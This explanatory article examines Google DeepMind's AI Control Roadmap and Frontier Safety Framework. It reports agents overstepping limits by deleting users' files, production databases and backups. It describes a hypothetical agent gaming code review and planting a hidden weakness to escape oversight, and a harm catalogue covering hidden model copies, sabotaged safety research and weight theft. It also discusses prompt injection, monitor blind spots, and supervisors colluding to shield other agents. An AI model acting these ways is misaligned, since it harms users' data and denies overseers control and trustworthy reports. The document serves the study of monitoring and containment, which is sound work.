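# Google DeepMind on AI Control: Monitoring and Containing Deployed Agents

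## What AI control means and why agents raise the question

AI control is the part of AI safety that deals with limiting the harm an AI system can do if it pursues the wrong goals. It was mostly a research subject until about 2025, but became a practical concern as companies gave AI systems access to their code, files and email. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, now argues that a company should monitor and contain its own AI agents in case they are misaligned, even when it has no sign that they are. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developer or user intends.

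An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, with limited supervision. If a user asks which files look out of date, a chatbot lists them, but an agent can also delete them. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes the usual cycle, in which the agent takes in an instruction and its surrounding context, and a language model makes a plan. The agent then carries it out using a file system, an email service or a web browser, often revising the plan as results come back. The agent could misread something in each round.

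A company might ask a coding agent to tidy its file storage, which holds temporary files, reports, unfinished projects and an old-looking backup that exists nowhere else. The agent's login lets it read, move and delete files, but nobody has told it which ones are off limits, because people rarely think to do so.

### How a clean-up goes wrong

The agent may misunderstand the instruction. It might take "old" to mean "not opened this year" and delete the tax records, or mistake a shared folder for a test copy. Something similar happened with OpenAI's coding agent Codex in the summer of 2026, when the model GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted users' files in a handful of cases, according to Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most often, the model was trying to set up a temporary folder by redefining the variable that points to the user's home directory, and it deleted the real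 home directory by mistake.

An overeager agent, by contrast, understands the goal well enough but pursues it past limits that the user left unstated. It might delete the only backup because it judges it to be clutter, or open a locked folder with a password it found in someone's configuration file. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat this as a failure of authorisation, since an agent can finish the job it was given and still do damage. They call an action overeager if the request neither explicitly nor implicitly authorised it, and it either changes something or reads from a place marked as sensitive.

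Their lead case closely resembles the one above. A user asks an agent to tidy a folder containing two pieces of trash, two project files, and a file named ".env.old" that holds the only copy of the passwords to the company's live systems. A cautious agent would remove the trash and ask about the rest. Three of the four products tested (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands) destroyed the passwords.

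Qu and colleagues tested agents on 500 such scenarios in about 7,500 runs. When the request included a paragraph spelling out what the user had consented to, Claude Code's overeagerness rate was 0.0%. Removing only that paragraph raised the rate to 17.1%. The software around the model also mattered. OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues, overstepped in 0.2–4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4–27.7% for the other three products. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product that ran it. These are not rates for everyday work, because the researchers kept only scenarios that contained a trap for a careless agent. Still, the differences between products show that a company can change how often an agent oversteps without retraining the model, by changing the software around it.

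In prompt injection, the harmful instruction comes from a third party. For example, someone plants a line in a document in the storage, telling any AI system that reads it to send the customer list to an outside address. The agent follows the instruction because a language model receives its user's request and the file's contents as one stream of text. Díaz and colleagues explain that current models do not rigorously separate the two.

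The remaining case is an agent that deliberately pursues a different goal. In the storage example, it might delete the logs of its own earlier conduct, keep a copy of the passwords for later, and report that it had only done a routine clean-up. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's long statement of its safety plans, sketches how a coding agent could develop such a goal. The developers reward the agent according to how many of its code changes go live. It learns to value getting changes accepted over writing good code, so it takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to look. Its record looks good, so the developers give it more permissions and less oversight. It then slips in a change with a hidden weakness that later lets it release code without review. The example is hypothetical, and Shah, Irpan and colleagues say they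 are unsure how likely training is to produce long-range goals of this sort.

Observers can find these cases hard to tell apart. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and all its backups at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task, while Qu and colleagues list it as an example of the harm caused by overeagerness.

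The word "misalignment" is also confusing because companies define it differently. Shah and colleagues apply it wherever an AI system "knowingly" causes harm its developer did not intend, and they use "knowingly" to cover any cause that lies in the model or its training, including habits the model could not put into words. By that definition, much overeagerness is misalignment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts dangerous actions into almost the same four groups but reserves the term for an agent pursuing a goal of its own, which the company wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see in practice. A company's statement that it has found no misalignment therefore means little without its definition of the term.

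### Alignment and control

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Control limits the harm if that work fails. Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's work on the safety of advanced AI, summarized the question for Fortune (2026): if alignment fails, "how can we mitigate harm anyway?" For the storage agent, alignment would mean training it to leave the only backup in place and ask, while control would mean giving it a login that cannot erase the backup, whatever it decides. Shah and colleagues present the two as successive lines of defence. They borrow the second from computer security and treat the model as an "untrusted insider", like a bank employee with keys to the vault.

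Researchers at the nonprofit Redwood Research coined the term "AI control" in December 2023, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. DeepMind made AI control part of its plans in April 2025, and the British and American governments have since endorsed research on it. By April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were presenting their own internal controls at a conference that the research organisation FAR.AI describes in *ControlConf 2026* (2026).

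Redwood Research's *AI Control* defines a controlled AI as one that is "unable to cause damage even if it is egregiously misaligned". Control is easier to test than alignment because it depends on what an agent is able to do rather than on its motives. To test it, a developer can instruct a model to try to cause damage despite the safeguards and see how far it gets. Showing that an agent is aligned would require establishing what it would do in situations nobody has tried, including those where it can tell that no one is looking.

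Models' motives have also become harder to test. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour in response. They cite a case in which standard alignment tests failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. If the tests cannot tell the two apart, passing them is weak grounds for removing the safeguards.

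A reasonable objection to AI control is that ordinary safety engineering might be enough, since most misbehaviour so far does not come from scheming. FAR.AI describes current misbehaviour this way in *ControlConf 2026*, and reports a near-consensus across the keynote talks that most of the risk lies in the future. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, DeepMind's announcement of its AI Control Roadmap, likewise write that most of the events their monitoring flagged did not stem from adversarial intent, and often came from misinterpretation or overeagerness. One possible reply, from Shah and colleagues, is that defences strong enough to stop an adversary should also stop an agent that is merely mistaken. This seems right for access restrictions, since an agent whose login cannot erase a backup can't erase it either by mistake or on purpose. It is less obviously right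 for monitors, since a monitor looking for signs of hostile intent may miss an agent that is trying to help but doing serious damage.

The other difficulty is that, as CSET notes, every safeguard adds friction, uses computing power and takes up skilled staff's time, which a company racing its competitors is reluctant to accept. Control is also not a permanent answer, because a sufficiently capable agent might get past any safeguard that people or weaker models can devise. The case for control applies to the period when agents are useful enough to deploy, too poorly understood to trust, and still weak enough to contain.

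### Monitoring, containment, human approval and audit trails

Containment limits what an agent can reach or do, and the company sets those limits before the agent starts. The agent's login might open only the folders that need tidying, and let it move files into a holding area but not erase them. Or the agent might work on a copy of the storage inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting other systems. These limits follow a rule security engineers call least privilege, which gives a user or program only the access its task needs. Containment works without anyone having to guess what the agent is trying to do. But the agent needs some access to do its job, and it could damage any folder it is allowed to tidy. People also switch containment off. According to Sottiaux, the Codex deletions occurred mostly where users had enabled full access and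 were running the agent without a sandbox.

With human approval, the agent lists the files it is about to delete and waits for a person to confirm. Díaz and colleagues recommend this for critical or irreversible steps, such as deleting large amounts of data. It would save the tax records, provided the person reads the list before confirming.

A monitor is a system, often another AI model, that reviews the agent's activity and flags problems. A synchronous monitor checks a command before it takes effect and can stop a deletion. An asynchronous monitor reads the record afterwards, so it can at most prompt a repair. At PocketOS, the database and its backups were gone in nine seconds, and a reviewer arriving an hour later would have had nothing to restore them from. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* describes a more recoverable case. In February 2026, the investor Nick Davidov reported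 that Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork, asked to organise a desktop, had deleted a folder with some 15 years of family photographs. Apple's support staff helped to recover them. A late alarm would have been enough in that case because the deletion was reversible.

An audit trail is a protected record of what the agent received, did and produced, starting with the first instruction. For the storage agent, it would contain the request, the files the agent opened, each command with its details and, ideally, its reasoning between commands. An investigator could then see that the agent had read a document with a planted instruction just before it sent off the customer list, and so tell a prompt injection from a mistake. An agent with delete rights over the whole storage could erase its own trail, on purpose or not, so the company has to keep the trail where the agent has no write access.

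### Agents inside the companies that build them

Most people use AI through external deployment, in which a developer offers a system to the public or to business customers. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this leaves out models that are sold publicly and also do sensitive work inside the company. They instead define it by the work a model does there: AI research, generating training data, testing models, safety research, and maintaining the systems that support these tasks. Their approach is better for the purposes of control, because the danger comes from what an agent can access, whether or not customers can buy the same model.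 Here, internal deployment means a developer's use of its own AI models inside the company, including models it also sells.

Internal agents may also run with fewer restraints. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that companies often do research with "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request.

Now suppose that the company with the untidy storage is an AI developer. The old folders hold training data, the monitors' code, and test results for earlier models. An agent that deletes the wrong results may destroy the only evidence that a model behaved badly. One that alters training data can affect the next model, which may do the same work with wider permissions. Pistillo and colleagues call the worst version a "misalignment cycle", in which misaligned agents sabotage the tests and training of their successors and each generation is more capable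 than the last. The cycle is a forecast. Their present evidence is that agents have tried to break into government websites and other companies' systems, which is serious but falls short of corrupting a successor.

Pistillo and colleagues report from Anthropic's own disclosures that the company already had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to its codebase and "led" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week. People read about 50 of those, which is at most about one in a million of all the agents' transcripts. Other AI systems therefore do nearly all the monitoring, and Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research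 Priorities* that human operators may struggle to verify whether that oversight works.

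## The AI Control Roadmap and the monitoring of a million coding tasks

On 18 June 2026 Google DeepMind published the AI Control Roadmap, its plan for overseeing the agents it uses internally. The full version is a 35-page technical report. Shah and Four Flynn, DeepMind's vice president of security and privacy, introduced it in an announcement and in press interviews. The plan covers the advanced AI that Google deploys within the company, though Shah and Flynn suggest it could serve as a model for the rest of the industry.

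Control is the last of several layers in the plan. Google starts with conventional security, such as sandboxes, protection for individual computers and resistance to prompt injection. Its main defence against misaligned models is alignment training, and it adds control in case that training falls short. Shah said in Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* that the first line of defence is always to align the system. Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, therefore overstates the change by calling this approach a pivot away from the usual focus on alignment.

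### The insider-threat argument

The roadmap starts from the possibility that alignment fails. According to Kahn, it acknowledges that researchers may never fully solve alignment. A company that deploys a misaligned model as an agent has given a valid login to a system that may work against the company.

Companies already face this situation with their own staff. An employee who turns against the company already has a badge and a password, so they don't need to break in. Because security teams can't tell in advance who will turn, they limit what each person can reach, keep logs and watch everyone for odd behaviour. Shah and Flynn conclude that Google should treat untrusted agents the same way, as possible insider threats.

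This argument holds even if no agent is hostile, just as a firm can require two signatures on large payments without accusing its accountants of theft. DeepMind assumes misalignment for the purposes of security planning, as Axios puts it, but believes that truly dangerous autonomous agents do not exist yet.

This makes the argument easy to accept in outline, but it leaves open how much precaution is enough. A second signature adds little work, but checking every command an agent issues takes much more computing power and time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely serious misalignment is and how much damage it would do, and Shah and Flynn estimate neither in the announcement.

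The AI Control Roadmap ties the strength of safeguards to a model's capabilities. As models get better at evading detection, Google plans to monitor them more closely, through four levels. As they become able to do more damage, it plans to move through three levels of response, from reviewing actions afterwards to blocking the most dangerous ones before they take effect. This fits the argument for AI control, because a company that waited for evidence of bad intent would tighten its safeguards too late. But the plan depends on good measurements of capability, and the announcement does not place any current Gemini model on either scale.

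Shah and Flynn also compare control to a driving instructor in a car with dual controls, who trusts the student but can brake at any moment. Google gives an agent permissions based on its verified behaviour and widens them gradually. The comparison suits an agent that makes honest mistakes better than a deceptive one. Learner drivers do not normally fake good driving to escape supervision, but the hypothetical coding agent in DeepMind's 2025 safety paper does roughly the equivalent. Gradual access is only as safe as the checks on the agent's behaviour. If those checks miss a good deal, an agent's record may be clean partly because its bad behaviour went undetected.

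### Where the comparison with an employee breaks down

Shah told Kahn that "AI is systematically different from humans". The most obvious differences are speed and scale. The PocketOS deletion was over before any colleague could have intervened, and a large developer may run tens of thousands of agents at once. Kahn concludes that companies need systems that limit which tools and data an agent can access, and systems that detect unusual behaviour in real time.

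Scale also matters because thousands of agents may run on a single model, and a flaw in that model could show up in all of them. While catching one thief usually solves the problem among employees, who differ from one another, a company that finds one misaligned agent has to consider whether every other copy is misaligned too, including those whose records look clean.

Much of what keeps employees honest, such as the fear of dismissal or prosecution, also has no clear equivalent for an agent, so the company relies more on access limits and monitoring. But it has some advantages over an ordinary employer. It can record every command an agent issues, read at least some of its reasoning, and run the same model through a staged test as often as it likes.

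Flynn's main concern in the interview is permissions. Companies usually grant access by role, so that a systems administrator can do things a receptionist can't. Some companies and software vendors are now extending this to agents by giving each one the same access as the employee it works for. Flynn expects this approach to fail as companies automate more of their work. It may become unclear whom an agent works for. One agent may do tasks that used to belong to several roles, and a company may want to use the same agent in many processes.

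If the storage agent works for a finance manager and inherits that manager's access, it can open the payroll while tidying old presentations, even though it doesn't need to. If it works for the whole office, it has no single person whose access it could sensibly inherit, and giving it everyone's access would make it more powerful than any employee.

Flynn instead proposes tying access to the agent's current task. The agent could read a customer database while preparing invoices and lose that access minutes later, when it moves to another task. A monitoring system would compare the agent's behaviour with what is normal for each task and cut the agent off if it strayed.

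Access control that adjusts to an agent's task would reduce the damage a misaligned or confused agent could do, but it is hard to implement. A person or another system has to establish which task the agent is doing. If the system relies on the agent's own description, an agent could gain access to the customer database by reporting that it is preparing invoices. The system also needs a record of normal behaviour for comparison, which doesn't exist for new kinds of tasks, and companies want agents partly for those. An unusual step might be a sign of trouble or a good solution, so a monitor that cuts off access whenever a step is ambiguous will stop useful work. Flynn told Kahn that Google already had a lot of its access control in place, but did not say how much of it adjusts to the task.

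### Three categories of harm

To decide what to guard against, DeepMind has drawn up a catalogue of attack methods that AI agents might use. It is modelled on ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Security teams use ATT&CK to check their defences one method at a time. Shah and Flynn write that DeepMind's catalogue lets the company track risks methodically and run safe drills to test its defences.

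MITRE bases its catalogue on observed attacks. DeepMind had far less evidence to work from, since it believes that truly dangerous agents do not exist yet. Its catalogue is therefore partly a forecast, and drills based on it test the company's defences against the attacks its researchers have thought of.

Kahn reports that the catalogue covers three categories of harm:

- **Loss of control** is the agent escaping the company's oversight, for example by setting up a hidden copy of a model that nobody monitors.
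- **Work sabotage** is the agent doing its assigned work badly on purpose, for example by quietly weakening safety research.
- **Direct harm** covers acts such as stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or destroying critical assets.

Direct harm and sabotage need different defences. Access limits are most effective against direct harm but do little against sabotage, because the saboteur uses only the access its job requires. For example, a safety researcher might ask an agent to compare two monitors and write up the results. The agent could choose test cases that make the worse monitor look better and describe the choice as routine, using only files it was supposed to open.

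Shah told Kahn that an agent could sabotage work through persuasion, by "presenting flawed results and hiding the flaws" so that people draw the wrong conclusions. The technical report includes this among the hardest kinds of harm to detect. Someone will eventually notice a deleted database, but a misleading result may go unnoticed until somebody repeats the work. To spot the flaws, a reviewer checking a queue of flagged transcripts would also need to know the subject well, which is a lot to expect.

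The examples describe hostile acts, but an agent can do much of the same damage by accident. An overeager agent can destroy a critical asset by deleting the only backup, and a careless one can confidently report a flawed comparison of two monitors. The catalogue is therefore also useful for sorting ordinary failures, and DeepMind has used it that way.

### A million coding tasks

DeepMind's evidence from real use comes from an internal prototype that monitors coding agents asynchronously and passes suspicious findings to people. DeepMind classifies each flagged event using the roadmap's catalogue. By June 2026 it had used the prototype to analyse a million coding tasks.

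Shah and Flynn found that most flagged events were not adversarial, which is good evidence that monitoring is useful now, even if no agent at Google is scheming. A company that rejected the insider-threat argument would still want to know that its agents were misreading instructions and deleting things.

The finding is much weaker evidence that deliberate misalignment is rare. "The majority" could mean 51% of flagged events or 99.9%, and Shah and Flynn do not describe the rest. They also do not explain how DeepMind worked out what an agent had intended, which is often hard to judge from outside, as it was at PocketOS. The finding also covers only what the system flagged. An agent that meant to deceive its developers would try to avoid looking suspicious, so the flagged events probably over-represent clumsy agents. For the same reason, it would be only mildly reassuring if no scheme had been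 reported among a million tasks.

Shah and Flynn write that the analysis allowed DeepMind's team to move beyond simple keyword filtering and identify patterns of behaviour. The Codex deletions illustrate the limits of keyword filtering. A filter that searched for "delete" would flag every routine clean-up, and it could miss the redefined home-directory variable that led to the damage. Redefining a variable is harmless in many programs and becomes alarming only in combination with what the agent does next.

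DeepMind also used the research to build a live monitor for Gemini Spark, one of Google's agents. Shah and Flynn say the monitor lets the company respond in real time to problems such as unintentional data deletion. The announcement describes a prototype that reviews coding tasks after the fact and a separate live monitor that draws on what DeepMind learned from the prototype. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* treats the two as one system, reporting that the prototype itself now serves as the live monitor.

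Starting with after-the-fact review makes sense because a false alarm takes up only a reviewer's time, whereas one from a live monitor can interrupt someone's work. Developers can therefore experiment more freely with after-the-fact review. But some lessons from coding agents may not apply to an agent with other duties. Shah and Flynn give no results for the Spark monitor, such as how many deletions it has stopped or how often it has intervened when nothing was wrong.

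The figure of a million tasks is also hard to interpret on its own. Shah and Flynn do not give the period it covers or the share of Google's coding-agent work it represents. They also do not say how many tasks the system flagged, how many of those flags people confirmed, or how many harmful actions it missed. Anthropic's disclosures for August 2026 are more informative on this point, because they at least show outsiders how thin the human review is.

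### Coverage, recall and time-to-response

DeepMind measures its monitoring in three ways. Coverage is the fraction of agent traffic that it monitors. Recall is the fraction of misaligned behaviour that it catches. Time-to-response is how long the company takes to react to a problem. The announcement gives no values for any of them, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a company's agents carry out 1,000,000 tasks, 100 of which are seriously harmful. The company monitors 90% of tasks, so if harmful tasks are spread evenly, 90 of the 100 are monitored. The monitors have 80% recall on those, so they detect 72. The company misses the other 28, of which 10 were not monitored and 18 were monitored but not detected.

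The monitors also check about 900,000 harmless tasks. If they wrongly flag 0.5% of these, they produce about 4,500 false flags. A person who spends five minutes on each flag, true or false, needs about 380 hours to review them all, or more than nine full working weeks. Fewer than 2% of the flags are genuine. The monitors in this example are fairly accurate, but harmful tasks are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless ones produces far more false flags than true ones.

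The share of harmful tasks that the company catches is coverage times recall, here 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A better monitor can't make up for gaps in coverage, since even a perfect one would catch only the 90 harmful tasks it checked. The number of false flags is coverage times the number of harmless tasks times the false-flag rate. Changing one or two of these figures shows how much each affects the results.

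| Invented case | Coverage | Recall | False-flag rate | Harmful tasks caught | False flags (approx.) | Hours of review (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90% | 80% | 0.5% | 72 | 4,500 | 380 |
| Every task monitored | 100% | 80% | 0.5% | 80 | 5,000 | 420 |
| More sensitive monitor | 90% | 90% | 2% | 81 | 18,000 | 1,510 |
| Fewer false flags | 90% | 80% | 0.1% | 72 | 900 | 80 |

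The more sensitive monitor catches nine more harmful tasks than the original but needs about 1,130 more hours of review, or roughly 125 hours for each additional task caught. That might be worthwhile if each of the nine would have destroyed a company's records, but not if each would have destroyed only an afternoon's work. Monitoring every task catches almost as many additional harmful tasks with about 40 extra hours of review, although the company would also have to pay to run the monitors on another 100,000 tasks.

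DeepMind's three measures do not include a false-flag rate. This is a serious gap, because a monitor could reach 100% recall by flagging everything, which would leave people to read a million transcripts.

False flags can also increase time-to-response. If the million tasks in the example take place in one week, the company needs nine or ten full-time reviewers to keep up. With five, the queue grows every week, and genuine alarms wait longer for review. The company may also notice the harm in the 72 caught tasks too late to prevent it. If 30 of them involved permanent deletions, asynchronous reviewers could only explain what had happened in those 30. A live monitor could stop the deletions, but if it blocked every task it flagged, it would also interrupt harmless work some 4,500 times.

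Recall is hard to measure in practice because a company knows only about the harmful tasks it has found. It can estimate recall by planting harmful actions and counting how many its monitors catch, but the result depends on how closely the planted actions resemble real ones. A monitor might catch 80% of planted deletions but a much smaller share of research with subtle, deliberate flaws.

Coverage has a similar weakness. If half the harmful tasks fell in the unmonitored 10%, perhaps because the company had left its newest tools out of the monitoring system, coverage would still be 90%, but the same monitors would check only 50 harmful tasks and catch 40. A hidden deployment, Kahn's example of loss of control, would not appear in the company's traffic count at all, so its dashboards could show full coverage while an unmonitored model ran on its computers.

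### AI systems as supervisors

In DeepMind's plan, other AI systems do the first round of review. Shah and Flynn describe them as trusted "supervisors" that constantly check a working agent's reasoning, actions and plans. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objected in Axios that a monitor might decline to report failures in order to protect another AI system, in which case "the entire oversight architecture breaks."

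DeepMind's answer is that it does not rely on any single safeguard. Shah told Axios that "it's always good to have multiple layers of defense", though the article presents this as a comment on the overall plan, not a direct reply to Song. The answer is weaker if the layers can fail together. Suppose that after alignment training, agents still attempt serious harm in one task in 10,000, and that monitors miss a fifth of the attempts. If the two failures are unrelated, one task in 50,000 ends in unnoticed harm. If the monitor shares the agent's flaw and never reports its attempts, the figure is one in 10,000, the same as with no monitor.

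Some of the other layers would still work in this case. A login without delete rights blocks a deletion whatever the monitor reports, and a sandbox does not depend on the monitor either. Human review is more vulnerable because people see only what the monitor escalates. A company could guard against this by also having people read a random sample of unflagged transcripts, a step the announcement does not mention. A small sample would still be unlikely to include a rare event.

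Overall recall figures could also hide the problem. Suppose 95 of 100 harmful tasks were mistakes and five were deliberate. A monitor that caught 80% of the mistakes and covered up all five deliberate cases would still have an overall recall of 76%, close to that of an honest monitor that caught 80% of all harmful tasks. Since most of the events DeepMind flagged were not adversarial, good results on everyday traffic would mainly show that its supervisors can spot mistakes. To answer Song, the company would need to test them separately on agents that were misbehaving on purpose, ideally agents built on the same model as the supervisor. Song's objection is conditional, and Axios reports no case of a supervisor at Google protecting an agent. But the objection does mean that a company has to show through testing that a supervisor deserves to be called "trusted," and Shah and Flynn do not explain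 how DeepMind decides this.

Oversight is also getting harder in general. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Status of the roadmap

DeepMind describes the roadmap, labeled version 0.1, as a work in progress. Flynn, a senior executive, told Kahn in June 2026 that the company was "pretty far underway" and that some of the work was in production, naming access control, detection and the monitoring of models' written reasoning. He did not specify which measures cover all of Google's internal agents and which cover only a few. The announcement sets no minimum for coverage or recall and no date for completing the remaining work, so outsiders have few specific commitments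 to hold the company to.

According to The Decoder, DeepMind nonetheless warned in a post on X that there is a "narrow window" for settling security protocols before systems of many interacting agents spread around the world. It published a paper for policymakers, *Three Layers of Agent Security*, on the same day as the roadmap.

According to Kahn, DeepMind hopes to fold the roadmap into its Frontier Safety Framework once the roadmap matures. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the company's protocols for severe risks from its most capable models. In October 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety and security report on a new model, already included a section on control.

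## DeepMind's safety framework and its use on Gemini 4 Argon

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google's procedure for deciding whether an AI model has become capable enough to need special safeguards. It also determines when Google must satisfy itself that the agent safeguards described in the roadmap are good enough. DeepMind published the first version in May 2024. Version 3.1 followed on 17 April 2026, six months before the general release of Google's Gemini 4 Argon model.

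The procedure depends on capability thresholds. Google defines a Critical Capability Level (CCL) as a level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company added no safeguards. To set a CCL, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause such harm, then determines the minimum capabilities they require. A Tracked Capability Level (TCL) is a lower threshold, for significant but not severe harm. Google has set two TCLs. One concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. The other, called stealth and situational awareness, is meant to flag models that might be able to undermine human control unless Google adds safeguards.

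Google can proceed with a model that is below every threshold without further argument, because it assumes the model can't contribute much to serious harm. Above a threshold, Google can no longer assume this and generally has to base its case on its safeguards instead. A model can cross a threshold without being misaligned.

### From risk identification to risk acceptance

Google first identifies risks by examining its models' capabilities, tendencies and access, and by drawing on outside research. So far it has identified four risk areas. Three involve misuse by people: CBRN attacks, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The fourth combines misalignment with machine learning research and development (ML R&D), the work of building better AI models. For each area, Google writes scenarios of how harm could occur, and these determine what it tests. Dangers missing from the scenarios go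 untested, and DeepMind's catalogue of attack methods has the same weakness.

Google then estimates how much harm a model could do without safeguards. It fully assesses each new frontier model before the first external deployment, though it can skip this for a small release to trusted testers. Google mainly uses early warning evaluations, which are tests built around one of the scenarios. Testers give the model suitable software and extra computing time, since people who want to misuse it may do the same. For later versions of the model, Google first checks whether the model's abilities have grown materially, using evidence such as its size and benchmark scores. Google repeats the full assessment only if the growth could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

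Google assesses ML R&D differently. It does not expect anyone else to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so besides running tests, it can check whether its own research has sped up. This evidence is more direct than a test score because it comes from the work the threshold covers. But only Google has this evidence, and it becomes available only after the speed-up has begun.

Models also improve between assessments, so Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL to warn that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the CCL corresponds to a score of 80 on some test and that scores rise by up to 15 points between assessments. The alert threshold should then be 65 or lower, because a model that scores 65 could reach 80 by the next assessment. If scores could rise by 30 points instead, a threshold of 65 would be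 too high, because a model that scores 60 could reach 90 without first triggering the alert. Google tests more often or adjusts the threshold if its safety buffer looks too small.

When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google draws up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. Security mitigations protect the model's weights from theft and tampering, including theft by the model itself. Deployment mitigations limit the harm a model can do in use, for example through monitoring, narrower access or further alignment training. But if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. This is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also means Google can respond to a crossed threshold by moving it, and the framework doesn't require Google to tell anyone.

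After choosing safeguards, Google estimates the remaining risk. Testers try to get past the safeguards, and for a model at a CCL, Google also makes a safety case, an assessable argument that the safeguards have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. Suppose Google wants a model to edit the code of its own monitors. The safety case might claim that no edit takes effect until a person approves it, and that reviewers caught nearly all the flaws that testers told the model to plant. A critic could dispute either claim, for instance by pointing out that the reviewers knew about the test and read more carefully than usual.

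Google leaves the decision to accept the risk to "the appropriate governance function". It gives no figure for an acceptable level of risk and acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It aims for safeguards in proportion to the expected harm, "balancing safety with innovation".

### How misalignment entered the framework

Version 1.0 of the framework dealt mainly with misuse, according to *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind's February 2025 announcement of version 2.0. The new version added deceptive alignment, which DeepMind described as the risk of an autonomous system deliberately undermining human control. The company planned to detect when models acquired the basic reasoning ability to do this, and it was exploring automated monitoring as a safeguard from that point on. It did not expect monitoring to remain sufficient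 for much stronger models. It did not know how likely such abilities were to arise, but it thought the field should prepare anyway, and it made a similar argument for the roadmap 16 months later.

Version 3.0 came out in September 2025. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) called the earlier approach exploratory and turned to models that could speed up AI research to a destabilising degree. They reasoned that such a model might act without direction, and that developers would probably build it into their own research. Version 2.0 had required a safety case before the general release of a model at a misuse CCL. Version 3.0 extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities.

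Misalignment remained a separate exploratory area until version 3.1 merged it with ML R&D. A member of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, reviewed the change in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and presumed that the two risks had similar scenarios and needed similar safeguards. There is a good case for the merger, since a model that does AI research has more opportunity to corrupt its successors than one that answers customers' emails. But a model might be a mediocre researcher and still be good at avoiding oversight, and without the new TCL it could fall below every threshold in the merged area.

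The merged area has two CCLs, both defined by research ability:

- **ML R&D acceleration level 1** applies when Google has used a model to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate.
- **ML R&D automation level 1** applies when a model can fully automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

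The phrase "any team" could mean at least one team or every team, and these are very different thresholds. A model might automate the work of a small group that tunes benchmarks years before it could replace the group that designs new models.

Google recommends stronger protection of the weights at these levels than at the misuse levels. On the research organisation RAND's security scale, it recommends level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation, compared with an enhanced level 2 for misuse. It adds that level 4 would work only if the whole industry adopted it. That is partly true, because a thief who cannot steal Google's model may steal a similar one elsewhere. It is less true of a misaligned model copying its own weights out of Google, because Google's security makes a difference there whatever its competitors do.

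### Safeguards for internal use

The rules for misuse and misalignment differ most on internal deployment. Google requires adequate deployment safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model outside the company, but for ML R&D and misalignment it also requires them for high-risk internal deployments. A deployment is high-risk if it involves uses that could enable a severe threat, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating ML R&D.

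The difference arises because misuse requires a person with bad intentions, and Google thinks background checks and access restrictions adequately address that risk among its own staff. Those checks do nothing about a misaligned model. An honest employee with a clean record can give such a model access to the monitors' code, which is the situation the roadmap is meant to guard against.

The table shows where Google has to find the remaining risk acceptable before it deploys a model, and whether it also needs a safety case.

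| Level the model has reached | External deployment | High-risk internal deployment | Other internal use | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No | No |
| CBRN TCL | Yes | No | No | No |
| Misuse CCL | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Stealth and situational awareness TCL | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ML R&D CCL | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

An agent that tidies old presentations would probably fall under "other internal use", even if it ran on a model that had reached an ML R&D CCL. If the same agent had access to the folders that hold training data and monitor code, its work would look much more like a high-risk deployment. This distinction improves on the 2025 announcement, which referred to "large-scale" internal deployments, because a single agent with the wrong access can do a great deal of damage. But agents often move between tasks, and somebody at Google has to notice when an ordinary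 task has become a high-risk one.

Google can also keep developing a model at any of these levels without meeting the deployment safeguard requirements, but it must still protect the model's weights.

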